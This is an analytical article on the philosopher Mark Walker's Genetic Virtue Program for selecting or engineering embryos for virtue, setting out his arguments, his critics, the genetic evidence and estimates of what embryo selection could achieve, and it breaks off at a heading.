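# Mark Walker's Genetic Virtue Program

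## What Walker proposed and why he thought education was not enough

The Genetic Virtue Program (GVP) is a proposal by the philosopher Mark Walker for joint research by ethicists, psychologists and geneticists. They would look for genes that make it easier to become truthful, just and caring, then use reproductive technology to give more children those genes. Walker offers the program as a supplement to moral education, which he thinks is not enough on its own. It is an early example of what philosophers now call moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, brain stimulation, genes or other biological means to make people morally better.

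Walker received his doctorate from the Australian National University in 1994 and holds an endowed chair in philosophy, according to New Mexico State University's *Mark Walker*. The Institute of Art and Ideas, in its biography *Mark Alan Walker*, describes him as a consequentialist (someone who judges actions by their results) who thinks humans have a responsibility to perfect themselves morally. He has also been active in transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human capacities. He worked on genetic virtue mainly between 2003 and 2010. His recent publications listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, mostly concern scepticism.

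### The texts

Walker wrote several versions of the proposal, and they differ in how much he promises. In a forerunner, an abstract for a transhumanist conference at Yale in June 2003 (preserved in *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA*), he argued that we have a duty, not just a right, to improve ourselves through technology. The program itself first appears in Walker's *Genetic Virtue* (2003), a long draft that is free to read online. The draft is dated 19 November 2003 but cites several works from 2004, so he must have revised it later.

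In August 2004, Walker presented the idea in Toronto at TransVision 2004, the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association, to an audience of about 125 that included the journalist Ronald Bailey. According to Bailey's *The Transhumans Are Coming!* (2004), Walker asked what would be wrong with allowing parents to test embryos to raise the chances of having honest and caring children, and concluded that the possibility deserved exploring.

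The published article is more ambitious. Walker's *Enhancing genetic virtue* came out in the journal *Politics and the Life Sciences* in September 2009. In its abstract he calls the GVP a "Project", speaks of a "moral necessity" to use it, and writes that we should eliminate evil. Six critics answered in the issue of March 2010. The contents page of Politics and the Life Sciences (2010) names Nicholas Agar, Athena Andreadis, Larry Arnhart, Russell Blackford, Jamie Bronstein and R. H. Sprinkle, and after them a seven-page rejoinder by Walker. In that rejoinder, *In defense of the Genetic Virtue Program*, Walker went back to the word "Program", gave its aim as an attempt to reduce evil, and admitted that most of the contributors were unsympathetic, "to put it mildly". (Cambridge University Press put the article and the forum online in May 2016, so citations with that year refer to the same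 texts.)

### Virtues, genes and embryos

A virtue here is a lasting disposition to act well. Walker's examples in the draft are truthfulness, justice and caring, in their everyday sense. A roommate who agrees to split a pie evenly and then eats three of the four pieces has acted unjustly. Someone who neither exaggerates nor plays down her accomplishments has Aristotle's virtue of truthfulness.

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A heritability of 40% for kindness would mean that 40% of the variation in kindness across the population is associated with genetic variation, not that 40% of each person's kindness comes from genes. A trait can even depend heavily on genes and have a heritability near zero. Genes give human beings ten fingers, but most people with fewer lost fingers in accidents, so differences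 in the number of fingers have little to do with genetic differences.

Two techniques could put the findings to use. In embryo selection, also called preimplantation genetic diagnosis, doctors fertilise several eggs in the laboratory, test the embryos' DNA and choose which to implant. They can choose only among the embryos a couple produces. Germline engineering changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the child carries the change and can pass it on. Walker noted in the draft that clinics already used embryo selection, but nobody had an established way to engineer embryos. Attempts to insert genes with viruses or by microinjection had succeeded sporadically, and he placed more hope in adding a whole artificial chromosome. Gene editing has since overtaken that idea. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, note that the editing tool CRISPR-Cas9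 has made it much easier to change the human genome.

### Who would do what

Walker uses the idea of enduring behaviour to connect ethical ideals with DNA. Aristotle held that virtuous acts spring from "a firm and unchangeable character", and psychologists define personality traits as behaviours that stay stable over time and across situations. Behavioural geneticists report that nearly all personality traits show moderate heritability. If virtues are among these traits, then genes may influence them too. The program can therefore work only if virtues are real traits, they are partly heritable, and geneticists can find and control the genes involved.

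Work on caring, for example, would begin with the ethicists describing the virtue. Walker takes caring to be behaviour that seeks to promote the good of others, with a parent's care for a child as the standard case. Following the philosopher Michael Slote, he adds that a caring person must balance concern for intimates against concern for strangers. Where that balance lies is a philosophical question, which the ethicists must answer well enough to list the actions one should expect of a caring person. For this purpose, Walker assumes that people have the virtue if they reliably behave as a caring person would. He calls this the behaviourist condition, and he knows that Aristotle would reject it.

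Psychologists then measure how far people live up to the list. Walker sees that this is harder than measuring shyness, because many personality tests rely on self-report questionnaires and few people will report their own callousness. He trusts psychologists to find ways around this because they often show "great guile" in getting subjects to reveal what they would rather hide.

The psychologists would also divide the virtue into parts, as they already divide extroversion into sociability, impulsiveness, sensation seeking and other subtraits. Walker suggests that caring might break down into nurturing, protection, empathy and comforting others. The psychologists might revise the ethicists' classification by finding that caring and kindness are one psychological trait under two names, or that caring for intimates and caring for strangers are unrelated traits. They would then use studies of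 twins, families and adopted children to estimate the heritability of each part. Walker allows that care for intimates might have a heritable component and humanitarian care might have none. He does not dwell on the awkward consequence that the program could then strengthen only one side of the balance Slote asks for, and might produce people who are more devoted to their families but no kinder to anyone else.

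Finally, geneticists would compare people who show the virtue with people who lack it and look for the genes that differ. Doctors could then select the embryos with the greatest promise for learning to care, or engineer embryos to carry more of the favourable genes. Walker expected the genetic findings, in turn, to lead ethicists to revise their list of virtues. He saw no technological obstacle to selection once geneticists had identified promising genes. Erik Bucy, who edited the journal, was less definite about the timing in his *Introduction* to the forum, placing the work "some time into the future".

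### The argument from evil

Why go to such trouble, when parents and schools already teach children to be truthful and kind? Walker opens the draft with a remark by the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who finds it hard to imagine what morality could be for if not to make our lives go better or the world a better place. Ethicists have had several ways of putting their ideas into practice. Aristotle wrote his *Nicomachean Ethics* partly as a teaching manual, social pressure has made people recycle, and philosophers have advised governments since Plato. All of these work on nurture. Walker thinks they run into a limit, and his reasoning in the draft comes to this:

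1. The purpose of ethics is to make our lives and the world better, and one of its aims is to eradicate evil.
2. Evil occurs in every known human society.
3. At least some of this evil comes from human nature.
4. Education and socialisation leave human nature as it is, so they cannot remove all evil.
5. We should therefore try to change human nature as well.

Walker uses the word "evil" in a secular sense. His examples are the rape and killing of children, the battering of women, the torture of animals for pleasure, and war.

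Walker illustrates the limits of education with a brawl he heard about on the radio in autumn 2003. About 90 teenagers fought with bats and knives. One died and three went to hospital in critical condition. Walker says we would blame the surroundings if this had happened in a war-torn or very poor country. But it happened in an affluent part of Canada, which is one of the richest countries in the world and commonly rated one of the best to live in. He asks where good nurture could succeed if it has failed there.

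The story is weaker evidence than he takes it to be. It rules out poverty as the cause of one fight, but not rivalry between groups, the influence of a crowd or poor supervision, all of which can occur in a wealthy suburb.

His general evidence is that no society is free of evil, a point he credits to Kant and says "cannot be emphasized enough." He adds an estimate by the anthropologist Lawrence Keeley, based on eight prehistoric societies, that about 15% of people born in prehistoric times died in warfare. This estimate counts against the idea that violence began with modern institutions, but the universality of evil isn't enough to show that evil is partly innate. Cooking is also universal, yet children learn it from their elders. Human groups everywhere face scarcity, compete with their neighbours and rely on imperfect adults to raise children, and these shared circumstances might produce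 cruelty in every society without any gene for it.

Walker anticipates part of this. He says that anyone who still blames nurture alone must suppose that we have yet to crack the "ethical code", and he finds this wishful because there is ample evidence that genes influence behavioural traits. His answer is reasonable, and he grants that the matter is empirical and that he may prove wrong. But his argument now rests on studies of heritability rather than on the universality of evil. Those studies concern differences between people, whereas the original argument was about a nature that all people share.

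Embryo selection can only act on genetic differences between embryos. If a readiness for violence is as much a part of human nature as having ten fingers, comparing kinder people with crueller ones will not reveal the genes behind it, and no embryo will be free of them. If geneticists instead find variants that make some people more caring than others, the program could select for those variants. But that finding would explain why people differ. It would explain why every society contains evil only if most of the evil comes from people with unlucky variants. That might be true of some violent crime, but it fits war badly, since wars enlist ordinary people by the million.

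The claim that survives is modest, and in places Walker wants no more. He says in the draft that his conjecture excludes only the extreme view that better socialisation could eradicate all evil, and leaves open whether nature accounts for 10% of our depravity or 90%. Such percentages make sense for differences between people, but it is much less clear what they would mean for the total of evil in a society. The size of nature's share still matters a great deal in practice, because if it were small, there would be little reason to work on embryos before schools.

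### Bronstein's objection

Jamie Bronstein, a historian at Walker's university, pressed this point in the forum. Bronstein's *Objecting to the Genetic Virtue Program* begins by suggesting that Walker may have identified the central ethical malady of the century, and compares his hopes to those of the researchers who faced polio and smallpox. But Bronstein argued that history does not support Walker's low estimate of what socialisation can still achieve. Bronstein cites, among other works, the essays of Robert Owen, the nineteenth-century reformer who believed that circumstances form character, and a newspaper column on the Harlem Children's Zone, a New York schooling and family support project. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014), a review of 85 publications, reports that the philosopher John Harris also thought this line of argument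 belittled the moral progress that traditional methods had already made.

Walker replied in the rejoinder that he had nowhere denied that socialisation could bring further progress, and that he had recently recommended improving it. He is right about the texts, since he says in the draft that better socialisation may minimise evil, and Specker and colleagues quote a similar sentence from the 2009 article. But that sentence also says that eliminating evil without a change in our natures "will never be possible", whereas the draft said only that "we may never be able to eliminate" it. None of the evidence discussed above justifies the stronger wording.

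The reply also doesn't resolve Bronstein's worry. Walker argues against relying on education because it cannot remove evil completely, but the GVP couldn't either, since by his own account genes only influence how people behave. If the test is improvement instead, the question is which method achieves more for the same effort, and history favours Bronstein. Canada reduced its losses to violence far below Keeley's 15% without altering embryos. Sprinkle, by contrast, argued, according to Specker and colleagues, that if evil may be a permanent feature of the human condition, we should temper our hopes of defeating it, and that he had never held such a hope.

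### The limits Walker sets

In the draft, Walker says the genes would make people "better equipped to learn how to be virtuous", but would not make them virtuous. A child with every gene for caring would still not become caring if she were raised by wolves or in a Nazi youth camp. Similarly, he says, a child whose parents had enhanced her intelligence would still have to study, but with good teaching she might learn more, and faster. In *Can Virtue be Genetically Engineered?*, Arnhart (2010) reports that Walker makes the same concession in the article, agreeing with Aristotle that inborn propensities are not sufficient for virtue, which also takes a lifetime of habit and judgment. Arnhart found this defensible, but complained that it is hard to reconcile with the talk of eliminating evil.

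Arnhart's complaint is fair, and it applies to the draft too. After many pages of qualifications, Walker ends by calling the GVP the only hope on the horizon for escaping what Hegel called the slaughter bench of history. Andreadis, a cell biologist, was harsher. In *The tempting illusion of genetic virtue*, she accused Walker of listing caveats while implying that they were doubtful. In the draft, for example, he says that virtues might have no heritable component, or that scientists might be unable to find or control the genes, but adds that he mentions these possibilities only for completeness and that neither seems likely.

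Two later papers take a position similar to the restrained version. Cherry and Fan describe both in their introduction to a 2026 journal issue on enhancement. Hanhui Xu, drawing on the Confucian philosopher Mencius, and Jennifer Lockhart, drawing on Aristotle, conclude that genetic engineering cannot supply virtue directly, though it may be permissible to use it to make people easier to train in virtue.

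Walker also sets aside the largest ethical question by assuming in the draft that society has already accepted genetic enhancement for other purposes, such as stronger immune systems or higher intelligence. He asks only whether to enhance moral character as well. Given that assumption, he defends the program by arguing that any objection to it applies equally to moral education. He concedes that cost could still be a reason against it, because if the GVP proved very expensive, the money might do more good in socialisation.

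Walker also has an argument for readers who think all genetic enhancement is wrong. Even if they are right, he argues, a ban may be unenforceable, and people are already searching for genes associated with intelligence. The realistic choice may then be between enhancing intelligence alone and enhancing virtue along with it. Walker thinks that someone who would have preferred neither could still prefer the world with more virtue.

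## Whether virtue has genes that could be found and chosen

The GVP depends on three empirical hypotheses: virtues are real character traits, at least some of them are partly heritable, and geneticists can find and control the genes. In the draft, Walker thinks the evidence favours all three, though he calls the evidence for heritable virtues "somewhat circumstantial".

### Character and situation

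Situationists in social psychology hold that circumstances, not character, explain behaviour. Most people assume instead that an honest person behaves honestly because of her character. If the situationists are right, there are no virtues in the traditional sense for genes to influence.

Their best-known evidence is an experiment that the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963. Milgram told his subjects that they were helping with a study of learning. Each subject played the teacher and had to give a learner an electric shock for every wrong answer. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks. The settings rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, with warning labels. At 300 and 315 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after that he made no sound. All 40 subjects went as far as 300 volts, and 26 continued to 450.

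Walker responds to situationism by favouring a mixed view, in which personality explains some behaviour and situations explain the rest. He notes that even Walter Mischel, whose 1968 research review started the situationist challenge, found an average correlation of 0.3 between character and behaviour.

He also thinks that Milgram's result may be evidence for character. The subjects may have shown fidelity, because they felt they had promised to finish. Or they may have had a trait of obeying authority, which is useful when people pay taxes or pull over for ambulances, and which is so robust that it persists when obedience seems to hurt someone. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had asked whether a defect of character can explain a two-to-one majority. Walker answers that it can, because people can have character traits without most of them having good ones. Milgram had expected Americans to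 comply less than Germans did under the Nazis, and he was wrong. Later researchers found even stronger compliance in non-Western societies, so Walker suggests that obedience may be a common human trait with a heritable component.

The mixed view is enough to keep the first hypothesis plausible. The obedience reading helps Walker less than he thinks. If everyone shares the trait, as with the number of fingers, embryos don't differ in it and parents cannot select for it. Fourteen subjects did stop before 450 volts, perhaps partly because of their genes, but we cannot tell from the experiment. Whether an obedient person does good or harm also depends on who gives the orders, which is close to the situationists' original claim.

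Mischel's correlation of 0.3 means that character accounts for only about 9% of the variation in behaviour (0.3 squared). Character predicts behaviour better over many occasions than on one, so more caring people might treat others better over a lifetime. But much of what Walker calls evil, war above all, depends on what ordinary people do when someone in authority tells them to do harm.

### The evidence for each virtue

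Walker says in the draft that genetic differences often explain 30 to 50% of the differences between people in a personality trait. Later estimates are similar. *Personality Genomics*, a 2025 review of the field by Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, gives a range of 30 to 60% from studies of twins and families. Vukasović and Bratko's meta-analysis of more than 100,000 participants, cited in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, put the figure at about 40%.

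The same twin studies also found that growing up in the same household does not usually make people more alike in personality, which Walker could have used against Bronstein. Ordinary differences between homes therefore seem to matter little. Education could still make a difference, because a reform that improved everyone's upbringing would not show up in a comparison between people who had all received it. The twin method also counts some joint effects of genes and home as purely genetic. For example, adolescents with a genetic leaning towards sensation seeking are more likely to act on it antisocially if their homes are permissive.

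But personality in general is not virtue, and the evidence for Walker's three virtues is uneven.

Caring has the best support. Walker starts with stories about animals, including one about a sick bonobo, new to his enclosure, who couldn't follow the keepers' commands until unrelated bonobos led him by the hand. Such stories suggest that caring has evolutionary roots, but not that people differ in it for genetic reasons. The human evidence comes from agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits psychologists commonly use. Agreeable people are compassionate, helpful and trusting, and Walker cites twin studies from the 1990s that found the trait moderately heritable. But agreeableness may be the wrong trait to use, because it also includes being good-natured and cooperative, and cooperativeness may not always be a virtue, since an uncooperative subject might have been the first to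 walk out of Milgram's obedience experiments.

For truthfulness, Walker mentions apes that give a false food call, wait for the troop to run towards it, and double back to the real food. He concedes that this may not be lying, may not be innate, and may tell us nothing about humans. His human evidence is antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis for which lying is one criterion alongside aggressiveness, irresponsibility and recklessness. The disorder is heritable. *Genome-wide association data suggest ABCB1 and immune-related gene sets may be involved* cites a heritability estimate of 69% in male American veterans. For antisocial behaviour more broadly, it cites an estimate of 32% from a meta-analysis of 51 twin and adoption studies.

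Even so, a set of traits can be heritable without every trait in it being heritable. Tielbeek, Uffelmann and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior*, cite twin estimates of 65% for aggressive antisocial behaviour and 48% for rule-breaking without aggression, with a genetic correlation of only 0.38 between the two. Largely different genes therefore influence the two behaviours, and nobody in these studies measured lying separately. A disorder that affects under 4% of American adults also does not account for most of the lies people tell. Walker admits that whether truth-telling is heritable in the general population remains an open question.

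The case for justice is the weakest. Walker offers three pieces of evidence:

- The primatologist Frans de Waal watched a high-ranking female chimpanzee help an alpha male drive off a rival. When the rival later turned on her and the alpha male did nothing, she chased the alpha male across the enclosure and pummelled him.
- The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that children everywhere pass through the same stages in reasoning about justice.
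- Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave people logical puzzles of the form "if P then Q". About 25% solved them when the subject was neutral, and about 75% when the puzzle concerned a social contract. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that evolution has equipped the mind with a special device for catching cheats.

Kohlberg's stages and the cheat detector are meant to be common to all humans, so neither is evidence of heritable differences between people. Walker here treats "under genetic influence" as if it meant "heritable", but embryo selection requires heritability. A talent for catching cheats is also not the same as fairness, since a swindler could use it too.

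### From single genes to thousands

Arnhart's main complaint is that Walker never moves from showing that traits are heritable to identifying the genes involved. In *Can Virtue be Genetically Engineered?*, Arnhart finds only two possible examples in the 2009 article. One is antisocial personality disorder, where the studies Walker cites show some heritability but identify no genes. The other is DRD4, a gene for a dopamine receptor in the brain, which two 1996 studies had linked to novelty seeking. Arnhart points out that a 2002 meta-analysis had found the link to be "small", and that Walker does not mention this.

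Arnhart's criticism was, if anything, too mild. Novelty seeking isn't a virtue, and its link to DRD4 comes from a period when researchers picked a few plausible genes and tested them in small samples. According to Schwaba and colleagues, nearly all the personality findings from that period failed to replicate, and large meta-analyses have shown that the popular candidates were mostly false positives.

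Genome-wide association studies replaced this method. Researchers test millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs and look for versions that are slightly more frequent in people who score higher on a trait. They need enormous samples because each effect is tiny and so many tests would otherwise produce false positives. A study of 4,000 Italians in 2010 found no such variants for any of the Big Five traits. Nature Asia's *Genetic variants associated with human personality* (2026) reports that the largest study so far, which Schwaba also led, combined 46 groups with up to 1.14 million participants and found 1,260 variants, 824 of them new. Common variants together account for an estimated 7.4 to 10.6% of the variation in each trait.

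That is far below the roughly 40% estimated in twin studies. Schwaba and colleagues suggest that rare variants, unreliable questionnaires and interactions between genes may explain much of the gap.

Genes for antisocial behaviour have been harder to find. Tielbeek and colleagues pooled data on 85,359 people from 28 samples and found one significant location, in FOXP2, a gene previously linked to speech and language. Common variants accounted for 7.7% of the variation in antisocial behaviour, whereas family studies attribute about 50% to genes. The team then combined the small effects of many variants into a polygenic score and tested it on new groups. Among about a thousand New Zealanders followed from birth to age 45, the score predicted childhood antisocial behaviour and juvenile convictions. Walker gives the battering of women as an example of evil, but the score did not predict violence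 against partners, though the group was too small to rule out a weak link.

So Walker was right that geneticists would find genes associated with traits like these, though not by the route he had in mind.

### Networks, side effects and changing circumstances

Andreadis argued that the search rests on a mistake about what genes do. In *Miranda Wrongs* (Astrogator's Logs, 2010), a popular version of her forum paper, she says there are no genes for virtue or any other complex behaviour. Genes encode proteins and RNA molecules, which work in networks that respond constantly to the environment. If an experimenter disables one important gene in an animal, related genes often compensate. Single genes can cause diseases, but Andreadis compares them to a car's screws or belts, whose loss can stop the car but which do not make it run. She likens any plan to change complex traits through single genes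 to planning a Mars expedition with Ptolemy's astronomy.

Walker's draft contains no such plan. He expects a virtue to depend on many genes acting together, with none sufficient alone and some interchangeable. Andreadis says much the same about networks and redundancy. Networks also don't prevent prediction. A breeder can select for milk yield without knowing how a cow makes milk, and a polygenic score likewise needs only a reliable statistical link between genetic variants and a trait.

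Andreadis also distrusted the twin studies because separated twins often know each other and grow up in similar homes. Newer research avoids this problem by comparing ordinary siblings. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child receives, so the genetic differences between siblings provide a natural experiment. Schwaba and colleagues report that polygenic scores predict personality differences between siblings as strongly as between strangers. So the genetic influence is real, even if Andreadis is right that it acts through a long chain of causes.

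Her other two objections are stronger. One is that each gene has several effects, so changing it for one purpose may do harm elsewhere. Geneticists call this pleiotropy, and it is the norm. In a study of about 1.5 million people, researchers found 579 variants associated with "externalizing", a tendency towards impulsive and rule-breaking behaviour. Of these, 93% lay in parts of the genome that earlier studies had linked to something else.

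Tielbeek and colleagues found that the genetic variants associated with antisocial behaviour overlap heavily with those for depression (a genetic correlation of 0.63), so selecting against one might also reduce the other. But the variants for externalizing are also associated with adventurousness. Arnhart, following Aristotle, describes courage as a mean between too much fear and too little, and says that people born near either extreme find courage hard to learn. Parents who chose the embryo with the lowest genetic predisposition to rule-breaking might therefore have a child too timid to stand up to a bully.

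Andreadis also objects that a trait perfected for one set of circumstances is worse for all others. Her example is the gene variant for sickle cell anaemia, which has survived because a single copy protects against malaria. She concludes that fixing virtue in the population would make people less fit, individually and collectively. The example shows that such trade-offs exist, but not that caring involves one.

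Agreeableness calls for particular caution because its genetics are less consistent than those of the other four traits. When Schwaba and colleagues compared the genetics of each trait across regions, age groups and questionnaires, the average genetic correlation was 0.72 for agreeableness and 0.90 for the others. They suspect that culture plays a part. If Americans find sarcasm more disagreeable than the British do, then variants that make people sarcastic will count against agreeableness in one country and not in the other. A score built in one place might therefore pick out children who merely seem nice by local standards.

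### What choosing among ten embryos would achieve

How much could parents gain with such a score? Suppose a couple has ten embryos and implants the one that scores highest for agreeableness. Let R² be the share of the variation in the trait that the score predicts in the general population. If we measure agreeableness in standard deviations, the predictions have a variance of R². Brothers and sisters differ less than strangers do. On average they show half the genetic variance of the population, so the predictions for the couple's embryos have a variance of R²/2 and a standard deviation of √(R²/2). The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so:

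expected gain ≈ 1.54 × √(R²/2)

The table applies this to four levels of accuracy. The last column shows where selection would put a child who would otherwise be expected to be exactly average.

| Share of variation predicted (R²) | What the figure corresponds to | Expected gain in standard deviations | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A recent score for conscientiousness | 0.11 | 54th |
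| 3% | A recent score for agreeableness | 0.19 | 57th |
| 10% | Roughly all that common variants could predict | 0.34 | 63rd |
| 40% | Roughly all genetic influence | 0.69 | 75th |

*A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* is the source of the 1% and 3% figures. The researchers studied up to 682,688 people and tested the resulting scores on 4,532 others. With a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, the chosen child would still turn out less agreeable than an unselected sibling more than four times in ten. If Mischel's correlation of 0.3 is about right, the expected change in her behavior on any one occasion would be about 0.06 standard deviations.

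Even these figures rest on the favorable assumptions that all ten embryos are healthy and that whichever one the parents choose will lead to a birth. With five embryos the multiplier falls from 1.54 to 1.16, and with two it falls to 0.56. The figures also assume that the parents select for nothing else, such as a low risk of disease, and that the score works as well for their child as it did for the people in the test, who were all of European ancestry. They further assume that parents are no more alike genetically than strangers, which is fairly safe here because people hardly choose partners by personality.

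Selecting against bad behaviour looks similar. Tanksley, Brislin and colleagues (2025), in *Do Polygenic Indices Capture "Direct" Effects on Child Externalizing Behavior Problems?*, tested a score for externalizing on 862 British twins and on 2,824 children with both parents. Within families, a child one standard deviation higher on the score had 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations more behaviour problems, depending on age. Choosing among ten embryos would therefore allow a reduction of about 0.14 to 0.21 standard deviations. The score predicts more in adults, at 9 to 10% of the variation, but the outcome is a mixture that includes smoking, cannabis use and number of sexual partners, which few ethicists would accept as a measure of vice.

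Germline engineering could in principle achieve much more, because it would not limit parents to the embryos they produce. But it is hard to know what to change. Suppose that 1,000 common variants contributed equally to the 10% and that the two versions of each were equally frequent. Changing one copy of one variant would then shift the trait by about 0.014 standard deviations, and ten successful edits would shift it by 0.14, which is less than selection already offers. There are probably many thousands of variants, so each edit would have an even smaller effect.

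Editing also requires knowing which variants affect the trait. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass to the child together, and Schwaba and colleagues say that it remains a challenge to tell which variant in a block is the cause and which are only inherited with it. This hardly matters for selection, because the chosen embryo carries the whole block, but editing the wrong variant would achieve nothing. Andreadis's warnings about networks and side effects apply fully to editing. Arnhart notes that even Gregory Stock, the writer on whom Walker relies for the prospects of genetic engineering, conceded that our biology "might prove too complex to rework".

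Intelligence is easier to select for than virtue, which matters for Walker's argument that we should enhance virtue too if people are going to enhance intelligence anyway. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes a score that predicts 16.4% of the variation in a test of reasoning and is only slightly weaker between siblings. Choosing among ten embryos would give an expected gain of about 0.39 standard deviations, twice the gain for agreeableness. Parents who wanted both would have to compromise, since the same embryo is unlikely to score best on both. With current scores, enhancing both traits, as Walker recommends, would produce cleverer children who were barely more caring.

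## Whether engineered virtue would be real, free and fairly chosen

Suppose geneticists could one day offer parents much larger gains than these. The program might still be wrong. Walker's general reply to ethical critics is what he calls the "companions in innocence" argument. In the draft, he calls an objection "indigenous" if it applies only to the use of biotechnology. Other objections apply to any attempt to make people better, including bedtime stories and school rules. He claims that no good objection is indigenous. In steps, his reasoning is:

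1. It is permissible to use biotechnology to enhance people in non-moral ways, for example by strengthening their immune systems.
2. We should try to improve people morally through education and socialisation.
3. Every objection of principle to the GVP has a counterpart that applies to education and socialisation.
4. We do not treat these counterparts as decisive against education and socialisation.
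5. We should therefore not treat the objections as decisive against the GVP.

Walker kept the argument in the 2009 article. Specker and colleagues quote him as writing there that if the GVP is wrong to promote virtue, "much current socialization and education is mistaken as well".

There is a gap between steps 4 and 5. An objection can apply to two practices but weigh much more heavily against one. A reprimand and a prison sentence both restrict what people do, but we may accept the reprimand and object to the prison sentence. Walker therefore needs to show that each objection is no stronger against the GVP than against education.

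### Imitation

One objection is that the program would produce virtuous behaviour but not virtue. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, act from a firm character and take pleasure in acting well. Walker's behaviourist condition covers only the firm character, so someone who told the truth because she couldn't help it would meet it without making the choice Aristotle requires.

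Walker answers in the draft that some philosophers see nothing missing here. Jeremy Bentham judged dispositions by their effects on happiness, and Julia Driver defines a moral virtue as a character trait that generally has good consequences for others.

His more important answer is that the GVP can do without the behaviourist condition. He imagines researchers who test 100 people for truthfulness and find that 60 reliably behave truthfully. A behaviourist could stop there. An Aristotelian would also remove five who take no pleasure in telling the truth, five who lack the required knowledge, and five who do not choose it, perhaps because they are compulsive truth-tellers. The researchers can then use the remaining 45 to ask whether truthfulness in Aristotle's sense is heritable. The same method would work for any conception of virtue if we can tell who has it.

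The sorting is harder to use than Walker suggests. A genetic variant might make people tell the truth more often without affecting their reasons. If 40% of the 60 truthful people carry it, and 20% of the other 40, it will turn up in 18 of the 45 Aristotelians (40%) but only 14 of the remaining 55 people (about 25%). Researchers who compared these two groups would mistake it for a gene for Aristotelian truthfulness, and parents who selected it might get a compulsive truth-teller. To find genes that affect motives, researchers would have to compare the 45 with the 15 who behave equally well for the wrong reasons. Those 15 are fewer and harder to identify, and geneticists already need enormous samples to study simpler traits.

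Some doubt that virtue can be measured. Walker replies that if we could never tell who was virtuous, moral education would be pointless too. He adds that we constantly make such judgments, for example that Cheryl is honest and John not particularly so. But a teacher can work with rough judgments and correct them as she gets to know a child, while a geneticist needs reliable judgments about the motives of many thousands of strangers.

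Some virtue ethicists raise a more basic objection. In *Why Moral Bioenhancement Cannot Reliably Produce Virtue*, Lebkuecher, Hornewer and colleagues (2024) defend that claim within a virtue ethics framework. According to Cherry and Fan, Jennifer Lockhart argues on Aristotelian grounds that virtue requires habituation and practical judgment, which people acquire through upbringing. She says that people made to act well by genes alone would be "quite defective people, unable to cope with language or culture", because human excellence depends on being open to upbringing. Walker could accept nearly all of this, since he wants genes that make people better learners.

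He could also draw some support from Yao and Wang's *How Does Biomedical Moral Enhancement Undermine the Essence of Virtue Cultivation?* (2025). They believe traditional methods can help people acquire genuine and stable virtues. But they allow that education and biotechnology both promote external norms and may both fail to reach a person's inner moral life.

### Freedom

One objection to the GVP is that it would make people like a mother mouse, who protects her pups but gets no credit for the virtue of caring because her genes have programmed her to do it. Walker replies in the draft by imagining a genetic clone of Abdul, a man who is virtuous in exactly the way Aristotle describes. If Abdul's genes did not prevent him from being virtuous, Walker argues, the same genes cannot prevent the clone from being virtuous. He calls the opposing view "bio-chauvinism".

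This argument is convincing for embryo selection, where the genomes resemble those of actual virtuous people, but less so for ambitious engineering. If engineers combined favourable variants from thousands of people, they would create a genome that no virtuous person has ever had, so there would be no equivalent of Abdul to cite.

Walker also replies that genes influence personality without determining it. On current evidence he could put this more strongly, because a child selected for agreeableness would often turn out less agreeable than an unselected sibling.

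But suppose genes did determine whether people were caring. Walker suggests that engineers could build the genes so that a drug such as tetracycline would switch them off. A person who declined the injection would be choosing to remain caring. He compares this to Aristotle's view of good habits, which become second nature and take time and effort to undo. (Andreadis, who works with such switches, writes in her Astrogator's Logs essay that she can barely get them to behave in uniform cell lines.)

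The option to switch the gene off by injection gives people less freedom than it seems to. Someone deciding whether to take the injection would decide with the gene switched on, and a caring person would refuse because she would see that becoming indifferent might harm her children. Her refusal would show that she endorses her character, and that has some value, but the gene would have shaped her endorsement too. Walker can fairly answer that a good upbringing also shapes how a person later judges that upbringing.

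Russell Blackford took Walker's side in the forum. In *Genetically engineered people* (Blackford, 2016), he endorses the thesis that there is no moral difference between genetic and environmental interventions that make children more likely to develop virtues. According to Specker and colleagues, he warns against crediting ourselves with a "spooky kind of autonomy all the way down". Nobody chooses the temperament they have when they start making choices, so a child whose parents selected her temperament has not lost a power that other children have.

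John Harris later defended the freedom to do wrong. Specker and colleagues report that he opposes any measure that makes immoral acts impossible, rather than making them wrong and giving us reasons to refrain. This objection applies to a device that blocks violent acts, but it has little force against the GVP as Walker describes it, because a child who learns kindness easily can still be cruel.

Bronstein asked more broadly in the forum whether moral perfection would be worth a large-scale loss of human autonomy. The philosopher David DeGrazia, whom Specker and colleagues also quote, thinks we should not exaggerate the value of freedom, because good behaviour matters regardless of how free it is. If the GVP shifts temperaments only a little, neither the moral gain nor the loss of autonomy is large.

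Jürgen Habermas has a different worry about freedom. As McConnell (2010) describes it in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, the worry is that parents' choices would fix their children's futures, and that selecting or modifying a child's traits treats her as an object rather than a person. McConnell tries to explain why this worry resonates with so many people, but argues that it fails.

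Habermas objects to the relationship between a child and whoever chose the child's genes for a purpose, whatever those genes are. Abdul and his clone have the same genes, but only the clone's were chosen, so Walker's example does not answer this objection. Walker claims only that the clone's genes do not rule out virtue, which may be true even if Habermas is right. He also does not have to answer Habermas in the draft, because there he assumes that enhancing health and intelligence is permissible. But Habermas's objection applies to those enhancements too, so anyone who shares it will reject the first premise of the companions in innocence argument.

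Embryo selection offers a partial answer that Walker doesn't use in the draft. Parents who choose among ten embryos decide which child to have without changing any child's genes. Chance put each genome together, and the child they choose would not have existed if they had chosen another embryo. The parents might still resent her if she grew up selfish, just as parents who want a concert pianist may resent a child who hates practising.

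### Credit

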